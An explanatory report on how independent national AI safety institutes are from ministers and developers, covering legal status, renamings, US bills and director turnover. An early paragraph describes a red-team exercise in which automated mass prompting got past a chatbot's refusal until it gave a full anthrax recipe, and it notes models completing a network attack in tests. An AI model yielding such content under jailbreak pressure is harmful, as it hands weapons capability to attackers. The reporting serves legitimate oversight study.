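# Independence of Boards, Evaluators and Appointments at National AI Safety Institutes

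## What the institutes do and what independence means for them

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. Most have no power to approve or ban a model. The United Kingdom launched its institute in November 2023, the United States announced one the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped these three together because each was a technical body inside government, worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Australia, Canada, France, India and Singapore now have similar institutes, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026.

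The institutes' work centres on evaluations, structured sets of trials that show what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. At the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), a "red team" acts as an attacker. The New York Times described four of its experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a full recipe. AISI staff pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the fault. AISI also tests how skilled models are. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

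The institutes also publish methods and brief ministers. In November 2026 the US centre, which is housed in the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comment on NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a task, such as building a weapon.

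### Origins

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced models that the government announced in April 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street, and the New York Times traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, as the technology secretary, Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). A week later, during the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate models, conduct research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

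The United States announced its institute during the same summit. The Commerce Department would create it at NIST, under an executive order President Biden had signed that week, to evaluate the most advanced models and develop standards for testing them, according to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute until January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that Congress never authorised or funded it. He compared its early budget to loose change from the department's sofa.

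In both countries, the executive created the institute by announcement, and later ministers changed it the same way. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, citing national security as a main reason. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre industry's main government contact for testing. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

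### Access by agreement

An institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Most institutes have no legal power to require this, so they rely on voluntary access agreements with developers.

In the United States, the White House negotiated promises of access with leading companies in 2023, before the government had an institute to run the tests. Reich thought that the negotiation had not been difficult, because the companies could then say that they were not assessing their own models, and an official test might help to protect them from liability after a disaster. Araujo and colleagues pointed out that companies also have a reason not to refuse, since doing so risks stricter enforcement later. In Britain, Sunak confirmed at the institute's launch that he had a deal for testing before release, as Landi reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global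 hub', Rishi Sunak says* (2023).

The agreements can give evaluators extensive access to developers' models. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators could see what the models could do without them. The parties had also renegotiated earlier agreements to match directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the government as well as developers shaped the terms.

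Developers that can refuse access can also limit it. In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) distinguished "black-box" access, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, from "white-box" access, in which they can examine the model's inner workings, and argued that thorough tests may need more than black-box access. AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models, and any institute that depends on goodwill can lose its access. Outsiders may not know the terms of access. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) in September.

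The European Union's AI Office is the main exception, since it can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act. The think tank CFG suggested in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that acting as both regulator and tester could make it harder for the office to build trust with companies.

### Why a finding needs believers

A company that thinks a regulator is wrong must still obey it or go to court. The US car-safety agency, for instance, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute can usually test systems but not set binding standards. The UK government stated at the outset that its institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. The institute's findings have no effect until a developer repairs the model, a minister acts or a customer hesitates because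 of them.

Few readers can check that finding. In 2023 the UK government complained that nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own evaluations. A government institute's findings can be similarly hard to verify, since hardly anyone else has the unreleased model with its safeguards removed. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore have to judge a finding partly by the people who produced it, and they will want to know who could have pressured those people.

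People can also trust an institute's findings too much. Reich worried that the public would treat the US institute as a safety certification agency when its staff had run only a narrow set of tests on particular risks.

### From whom, in what, and protected by what

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an institute its new model three weeks before launch. The developer has promised to build data centres in the country, and the government wants the launch to go ahead on time. The institute's evaluators find that the model can break into a water plant's control system without human help in about three of every hundred attempts.

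Independence here means freedom from outside direction, and an institute can be independent of one party but not another. Ministers and the developer both want the launch. A security agency may want the institute to stay silent, either to give the water company time to repair its systems or because the agency would like to use the same capability. Whoever funds the institute can cut its budget the next year. The British founding paper called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but contained no similar promise about ministers. Funding can also come from outside government. Stanford lent Reich to the US institute at no cost to the government, under a law that lets outside bodies pay for federal employees.

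An institute may be free to choose its people, choose its tests, reach its findings or publish them, and it can have some of these freedoms without the others. Some outside influence over this work is legitimate. Elected governments set priorities, so a minister can ask for more research on cyberattacks. But a minister who asks the institute to drop the water-plant tests after hearing the result is interfering with a finding.

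An institute may be free to publish some kinds of work but not others. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November that ran in La Nación, described how the US centre had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular systems. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. About two weeks after the story appeared, the centre released its draft guide on measuring uplift, which explained how to run a test but did not include results for any particular model.

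An institute's independence also depends on whether law, custom or reputation protects it. A law can forbid a minister to dismiss the director without a stated cause, or require the institute to publish, and a court can enforce either rule. Custom is weaker because it protects the water-plant result only for as long as ministers keep to any habit of leaving draft findings alone. Reputation can deter ministers from interfering, because staff may then resign and foreign institutes may stop trusting the results. Some developers told CFG, anecdotally, that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. Damaging that kind of standing would be a loss for the minister as well as the institute. A new institute has not yet built a reputation that could protect it.

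### Where the result could bend

Several people handle the water-plant finding before anyone outside the institute hears of it, and it could change at each step without anyone lying.

Independence matters first for the evaluators, because they decide how thoroughly to test a model. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of seeing no successes is about 74% with 10 attempts and about 5% with 100. An evaluator who is short of time, or who hopes for a job with the developer, can run the smaller test and truthfully report that the model failed every time. Testing the model only with its safeguards on could have a similar effect.

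The director then decides what the result means. "The model can attack a water plant" and "the model showed limited and unreliable capability in a simulated setting" could both describe the same data. A director whom the minister can dismiss at will has a reason to prefer the milder wording, even if the minister never asks for it.

A board might help or hurt, depending on its powers. A governing board, which can decide strategy or budget or dismiss the director, could defend the director against the minister, but it could also cut the cyber team from next year's plan. An advisory board can only give advice, which its recipient may ignore. Its members could still warn the director against a soft summary, though a member with ties to the developer could argue for one.

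Finally, publication rules determine whether the institute publishes before the launch, after it, or never. The developer might also have a contractual right to ask for cuts. There is a legitimate reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of the attack would help other attackers. But this makes interference hard to detect, because outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are holding back a report to protect the water supply or the launch date.

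### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is protection from outside direction written into law or binding rules, while actual independence is the freedom a body has in practice. A body can have either one without the other.

The Associated Press story suggests how formal independence can differ from independence in practice. The AP called CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement can change whom the staff try to please without changing any rule. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, in which case developers would be influencing the centre through the White House. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps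 money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, so the account rests on the two former officials.

AISI is the opposite case. It sits inside a ministry and so has little formal distance from government, yet it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Those reports are fair evidence that it is independent from developers in practice. They are much weaker evidence that it is independent from ministers, because testing that would take a finding ministers would rather not hear, like the one in the invented case.

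A public body is captured when it serves those it is meant to check. This can happen without a bribe or even a request, because an institute that needs next year's model from the same developer has a reason to be lenient this year. Araujo and colleagues reported concerns that close ties to industry could distort oversight, especially where it rests on commitments that companies proposed, and that voluntary testing could weaken support for binding rules. They recommended openness and a strictly technical role, with regulation left to other agencies. This makes sense, because a company gains less from capturing a body that grants no licences. But Reich's account of why companies welcomed testing suggests that a favourable official result is valuable to them too.

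Independence is also easily confused with impartiality and expertise. *Impartiality* means treating evidence evenly, and an institute free from all outside direction could still lack it. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick asked CAISI to evaluate both American and adversary systems, and also to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Staff with both tasks might judge a foreign model more harshly even if nobody asked them to. *Expertise* is also distinct from independence, because an evaluator who does not know how to attack a control system will miss the water-plant problem however free she is to report it. Bringing in expertise can also reduce independence somewhat. The British institute, for example, planned from the start to take staff on loan from AI companies.

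*Accountability*, the duty to answer to someone for one's work, is in more direct tension with independence. The UK government justified state testing partly by saying it would be publicly accountable, and an institute that nobody could question might publish a mistaken finding and leave the developer with no remedy. The two can coexist if they apply to different things. In the invented case, parliament may ask the director what the tests cost and whether the evaluators ran them properly. The government may read the finding, accept it and still decide to support the launch, and voters can hold it responsible for that decision. Independence means that the government may not change the finding before it decides.

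## Legal status: ministry unit, statutory body or outside organisation

A government's power over an institute's findings depends partly on the institute's legal form. The simplest form is a ministry unit, a team inside a government department with no law of its own. A statutory body has its existence or duties set out in an act of parliament. An outside organisation, such as a non-profit company, is not part of the government, though it may work under a government contract or licence. These forms can overlap. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, is an ordinary part of the European Commission but has legal duties under the AI Act.

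The forms differ most in what ministers can do without asking parliament:

| | Ministry unit without a statute | Body or duties set in statute | Outside organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename it | Minister decides | Needs a new law if the statute gives the name | Its own board decides |
| Change its tasks | Minister decides | Minister may add tasks but cannot cancel legal duties | Government can change only its contract or licence |
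| Merge or move it | Minister decides | Depends on whether the statute names a host | Its own board decides |
| Close it | Minister decides | Needs repeal, unless the statute has an expiry date | Government can withdraw money or recognition but cannot dissolve it |

A statutory body's protection depends heavily on the wording of the law. If the statute names the body but not its host, ministers can move it. They can also cut the staff who carry out its legal duties without changing the duties themselves. Ministers have less control over an outside organisation, but it may not last long if it loses its government contract.

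These powers can affect an institute even if ministers never use them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses AI governance partly by the philosopher Philip Pettit's test that nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Those affected must be able to challenge a decision in practice and have it reviewed. The paper applies this test to people affected by AI governance, but the test also fits the director in the water-plant case. If the minister could merge her institute with another agency next month and she could not contest it, she would have a reason to be careful today.

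### Britain and the United States: units without a statute

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis. CFG reported in 2024 that the government meant it to work as a "startup within government". Within 81 days it had published a progress report and hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The EU's AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit after more than 104 days. Legal form cannot explain the whole gap, because the AI Office also had a law to enforce and grew out of existing institutions, but British ministers could set up a testing team without waiting for a bill.

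Although no statute established it, AISI received more than £100 million in initial investment, and the government committed to maintaining its 2024/25 level of yearly funding until 2030. A later government can revise that spending commitment without repealing any law.

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies that make the most advanced models. After Labour won, CFG noted that the timing and scope of the new rules were unknown. The new government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, but the institute still has no statute. Keeping one promise would not fulfil the other. Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing and still leave AISI as a team that the technology secretary can rename or close, or it could protect AISI by law while leaving developers free to refuse it access.

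The US centre is in a similar position inside NIST. Congress has never set out the centre's purpose in law and, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, had still not authorised it in June 2026. Congress does control the centre's funding, and has given it less than the British government has given AISI. The centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CFG considered the centre more exposed than AISI to short-term politics because its money comes one year at a time.

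### What the renamings cost

A minister who can rename an institute alone can usually change its work as well, so a name change is a useful test of how well the law protects the institute. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick needed a vote in the legislature to rename the institutes in 2025.

Before the change, the American institute was supposed to publish safety benchmarks and develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described the new priorities as voluntary security standards, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a search for hidden "backdoors" in foreign models. Some of this overlapped with the old work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing in January 2026 that the centre had kept "many of the same functions" under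 both administrations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He still wants to establish the centre in law, because he thought it unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency and wanted one with a long-term mission.

Officials can also change an institute's emphasis without renaming it. At the same January hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported putting the centre into law but said it should focus on standards, which he considered NIST's real strength. In July he told the same committee that it needed money to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation". A centre can do both jobs, but a director planning a year's work would want to know which had priority, and the centre had no statute that could settle this.

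The second American renaming shows more exactly what a statute would protect. In late September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October the press was calling the centre CAISSI, which follows the new usage. The order covers official communications and "other non-statutory documents", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). For now, it gives the new term the same meaning that federal law gives "artificial intelligence". A president cannot rewrite an act of Congress by order, so if Congress had named the centre, its legal name would have stayed the same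 until Congress changed it, although officials could have used another name in speeches and press releases.

Other changes in 2026 mattered more than the name because they affected who ran the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him, according to a report in The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre had also lost influence elsewhere in the government. In summer 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The participants included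 the Commerce Department but not the centre, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

It is reasonable to leave ministers this freedom. AI has changed so fast since 2023 that a detailed statute from that year might now oblige evaluators to run obsolete tests. CFG also listed adaptability among the things new institutes would need most. A government may also have good reasons to move testers closer to the officials who must act on their results. But a statute can leave the choice of tests open and still fix the institute's name, its host and who its director reports to. Under such a statute, the White House could have made the case for its October plan to Congress, and a developer or a foreign institute could have read the arguments. Instead, outsiders learned of the plan from an unnamed official.

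### Legal duties in Europe and borrowed hosts elsewhere

The AI Office has firmer legal backing than AISI or the US centre, but only for part of its work. The AI Act makes it responsible for enforcing rules on developers, and the Commission cannot drop that duty unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments change the Act. Its role as Europe's AI safety institute has a weaker basis. CFG found that the office was originally meant to carry out the Act, and that the Commission added the institute role when governments announced an international network of institutes. The Commission could presumably remove that role just as easily.

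CFG suggested that the AI Office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new institution, perhaps a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That would separate testers from regulators, but the testers would need their own legal basis. Whatever its duties, the AI Office is also closely tied to the Commission. It is part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, and its first €46.5 million came out of existing budgets. CFG expected the legislation to keep the Office's funding stable but could not say at what level.

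Several other governments placed their institutes within existing organisations. CFG recorded these arrangements in 2024:

| Country | Body | Host | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Inria, a computer science research institute, and LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory | Unclear |
| Japan | Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation | S$50 million setup grant in 2022 |

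Canada set aside C$50 million in its federal budget to fund its institute from 2024 to 2029. This is small compared with British funding but steadier than the American centre's yearly allocation.

An established host can partly protect a new institute. A French minister who tried to close Inria would meet resistance from scientists outside AI safety. But the minister could end the testing programme without closing Inria, so the protection may not extend to the work that most needs it. A host can also have competing aims. CFG observed that the Singaporean centre and the AI Office both had wide remits and had to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. An evaluator whose colleagues promote AI to businesses could feel pressure from them even without a minister's involvement.

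### What the American bills would fix in law

Members of Congress have been trying to establish the American centre in statute since before it took its current form. In the previous Congress, Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which Tech Policy Press covered in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. A Senate committee approved a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Neither bill became law.

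In February 2026, Todd Young, a Republican, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and two other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that also covered state laws, schools and the workforce. Obernolte then put the provisions on the centre into a separate bill, H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). He introduced it on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives.

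The table compares the sections of each text that deal with the centre. For H.R. 9363 it uses the version drafted for introduction.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | Commerce Department, with no requirement that it be in NIST | NIST |
| Who appoints the director | Commerce secretary, acting through the under secretary for standards | Commerce secretary | No separate director mentioned; NIST's director sets up the centre |
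| Required experience | Enough to advise and lead on the centre's duties | None | None |
| Fixed term | None | None | None |
| Limit on removal | None | None | None |
| Conflict rule for the director | None | None | None |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | None |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 3 years | None |

None of these sections gives the director a fixed term, limits the grounds for removal or contains a conflict-of-interest rule for the post, though federal ethics law would still apply. When an American statute does not say how an official can be removed, whoever appointed the official can generally do so, subject to any civil service protection. The commerce secretary would therefore keep most of his current power over the director under either House text.

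The lack of a conflict rule is most striking in the Great American AI Act draft. The draft would have the centre license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that would check whether developers were following the law and managing catastrophic risks adequately. The director would write conflict-of-interest rules for these auditors and could suspend or revoke their licences. The section sets no such rule for the director, who would have more influence over developers than any single auditor.

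H.R. 9363 would have given the centre some protection had it been law in 2026. The president could not have changed the centre's legal name by order. The secretary could have commissioned a study on moving the centre out of NIST, but he would have had to send it to two congressional committees, and the centre would have had to stay in NIST in the meantime. The director would have had a right to join any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convened, which might have secured the centre a place in Gold Eagle. But the bill would not have stopped Lutnick from inviting White House officials to help manage the centre, or protected the two directors who left in 2026 within about three months of their appointments.

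Both House texts would also let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. In the water-plant case, this could help if a commerce secretary wanted to suppress the result, but it would help much less if the White House did. The earlier draft has the director report to Congress each year, while H.R. 9363 gives that task to the secretary, who could describe the centre's work and staffing problems in whatever terms suited him. H.R. 9363 is therefore weaker on reporting, although it is stronger in fixing the centre at NIST and requiring a qualified director.

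The expiry dates limit the protection further. If Congress enacted H.R. 9363 and then failed to renew it, the section would lapse after five years, and the centre would again exist only at the executive's discretion. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law about a fast-moving technology, but it would also let opponents of the centre remove its legal protection just by blocking a renewal vote.

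#### Money and the vote in committee

The House Science Committee reported that it approved H.R. 9363 in June 2026 by 29 votes to none. Obernolte replaced the original text with a version that the committee described as making "conforming and technical changes". Members then added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs and on AI systems that carry out AI research. According to the committee's summary, none of the amendments concerned the director's appointment or removal. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). One clause of the version prepared for introduction still used the old name.

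Members disagreed more about the centre's size than about whether it should exist. The bill's $20 million a year would double the centre's recent funding, but Obernolte thought the centre would need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much was needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed outside the normal rules on federal pay and appointments. The bill as introduced would let the secretary hire at most 15 this way.

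These figures are only authorisations, so Congress must still approve the money in a separate spending law. A statute could therefore give the centre a permanent name and a list of duties without giving it enough evaluators to perform them.

#### Where the bills stand

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte said then that he might combine them into one bill for a December vote. The draft's rules for developers and auditors had gone into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he hoped would get a committee hearing in November.

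A failure this winter would not necessarily end the effort. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and H.R. 9363 had a Democratic co-sponsor and the votes of Democrats on the committee. But the new majority might want a different kind of law. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require government reviews of powerful models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would conduct the reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

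If both bills passed, the centre would have a basis in statute, but the NSA would have the power to demand models. Developers might then give their best access to the NSA, because it could delay a launch. Congress can therefore sideline an institute as effectively as a minister can, even if the law protects the institute's existence. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest in the water-plant case, since an intelligence agency might have a use for a model that can break into foreign control systems.

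### Moving the tester outside government

After the events of 2025 and 2026, putting the testers outside ministers' control has an obvious appeal. In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee the most advanced AI. NDTV compared the idea to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and those that deal with the public must generally belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

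A commerce secretary could not rename such a body or move its senior staff to the White House, and it could keep the same mission from one administration to the next. It might also hire more easily. Kratsios told Congress in July that the government struggles to recruit expert testers because they can easily earn more at private companies. A body funded by those companies could offer competitive salaries.

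The main objection is that the body would depend on industry instead of government. In the water-plant case, the minister could no longer threaten the director's budget, but the developer would help fund it. If the industry also led the body, the developer and its competitors would help decide how many attempts counted as a thorough test. They might prefer a short test because each of them would have to pass it. Large companies could also favour expensive procedures that smaller rivals could not afford. Companies could influence testing in either way without interfering with a particular finding.

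Outside status is not enough, as FINRA's design shows. FINRA's members cannot leave when they dislike a ruling, and a public agency can overrule it. Without compulsory membership, a developer facing a bad result could withdraw from an AI body, as it can from today's voluntary agreements. Compulsory membership would need a law, and a public supervisor would bring back some of the government influence the model was meant to remove. This arrangement would still be an improvement if the supervisor had to act openly and give reasons, because ministers can now put pressure on an institute in private.

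An institute can take industry money and keep some independence from industry, provided that the companies cannot decide whether to pay. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the centre itself could charge large developers and licensed auditors fees to recover its costs. The director would have to set the fees through a formal public procedure, and they could not exceed those costs. A company that owes a legally fixed fee has less leverage than one that contributes voluntarily, because it cannot reduce its payment after an unwelcome finding.

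The FRONTIER Act would divide the work between public bodies and private auditors, who would review the developers. Under the original draft, the auditors would need licences from the government's centre, which would receive their reports and could refer violations to the attorney general. Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said outside auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates. But Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His objection is strongest for tests involving weapons, where an evaluator may need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer.

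Licensing would not settle who controls the director either. An auditor that had just failed a major developer would depend for its licence on the director, whom the commerce secretary had appointed and could probably dismiss. If the secretary wanted the developer's launch to go ahead, he could put pressure on the auditor through the director.

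## Appointing and removing the director

A minister can influence an institute by choosing a director who is unlikely to cause trouble or by dismissing one who does. A rule can limit one of these powers without limiting the other. It therefore helps to consider what a safeguard at each step of an appointment would prevent.

| Step | Possible safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the job | Qualifications fixed in advance | A director who cannot judge the evidence, or a job written around a favourite |
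| Searching | Public advertisement | A choice from the minister's own circle |
| Vetting | Security checks and disclosure of finances and past employers | A hidden stake in a developer, or a security risk |
| Deciding | A panel that ranks the candidates | Personal or party favour |
| Consenting | Agreement by a second body, such as a legislature | A choice the minister could not defend in public |
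| Setting the term | A fixed number of years, longer than the life of a government | A director who needs the minister's goodwill to stay on |
| Removing | Dismissal only for stated reasons | Punishment for an unwelcome finding |

The recruitment rules affect who becomes director, while the term and the removal rule affect how freely she can do the job. In the water-plant case, a panel might have picked the director from fifty applicants, but the minister could still dismiss her tomorrow. If tenure is secure but recruitment is not open, the minister could appoint an old friend for a guaranteed seven years, and the friend may soften a report without any pressure, even though an honest one would not put his job at risk.

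Some of these steps can also weaken independence. Vetting should reveal whether a candidate owns shares in a developer, but a government can use the same process to reject people for their politics. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because vetting is usually confidential. An appointment can also depend on the informal consent of an official outside the appointing department, who can then block a candidate even though no rule mentions this power.

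### The directors of the US centre

Congress has set no rules for the post of director, so the Commerce Department has been free to handle most of these steps as it chooses. It named the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024. Kelly, who had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump's inauguration. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* described her departure as a resignation. A new administration may not need to dismiss its predecessor's appointees, since many expect to be replaced and leave first.

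It is unclear who ran the centre for the next 14 months. In July 2026, Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Trump administration had lost three testing chiefs in about a year, but it named only the two who left in 2026. The third might be Kelly, although she had left 17 months earlier, or someone who led the centre after her.

#### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him within days. The department confirmed the change, but the only reason Mitchell (2026) quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* was an official's remark that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.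 The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a supply-chain risk.

The accounts also differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell's sources said that he was still going through the formalities of joining when the department selected someone else, and her article withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave the centre. The Post reported that officials had asked him to resign as director. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, likewise wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into his tenure (Khanna, 2026). The difference matters because safeguards on dismissal generally protect only people who have taken office.

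If the Post's account is right, something went wrong in the vetting. Burns's past employers were known, and anyone checking him for conflicts of interest should have considered them before the department chose him. Commerce may have considered them and found them acceptable, or nobody may have consulted the White House until late. Either way, the White House would have vetoed him though no rule gave it that power, and it would not have had to explain why.

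Governments have good reason to be cautious about hiring people from AI companies, but a government acting on that concern would normally announce a rule in advance and apply it to every developer. If officials rejected Burns because of one company that had quarrelled with the Pentagon, they were protecting the administration's position in that quarrel more than the centre's impartiality. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that getting a government job depended on their employer's standing with the White House, which would discourage some of the people best able to run difficult tests.

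#### Chris Fall

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice because he had managed government science and the Commerce Department's leaders already knew him. He had been a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Before that, he had spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for federal agencies, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

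On 20 July, three months after Fall's appointment, the department confirmed that he was resigning. It gave no reason, according to Reuters reporter Rozen, and the president's spokesperson declined to comment. An unnamed Commerce official then told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. In his letter, Khanna cited reports that the White House had abruptly ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked Lutnick for the specific justifications for their removal by 1 September.

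The official account is plausible, but nothing the department said in April supports it. Its spokesman told Mitchell then that Fall would "serve as the next Director", without calling him acting or interim. The official also told Axios that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took office on 30 June, so he had been searching for at most three weeks when Fall's resignation became public. That timing fits both a planned handover and a decision in early July to replace Fall. The claim that the White House forced Fall out is no better established, since Khanna was relying on press reports and opposes the administration.

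Even if the most innocent explanation is true and the department knew that Fall would soon leave, it let the public believe that the centre had a director who would stay while companies were deciding how much access to give it. The centre announced its new access agreements in May, during his three months in charge.

#### Arvind Raman

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since Fall left, while continuing to run NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but it does not appear to have named one by December 2026. The vacancy became more important in October, when CNA reported the plan to move senior officials to the White House. A permanent director appointed now would have to determine which of the centre's leaders still reported to her.

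### The directors of AISI

AISI has had a steadier succession. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was still in post in July 2025, when the international network of institutes elected him chair in Kelly's place. The science department then promoted him to interim director general for AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him at AISI. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

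That summer, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's host, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The government announced the transfer on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). De Zoete's appointment became public a month later, so he is the first permanent director to work under the Cabinet Office.

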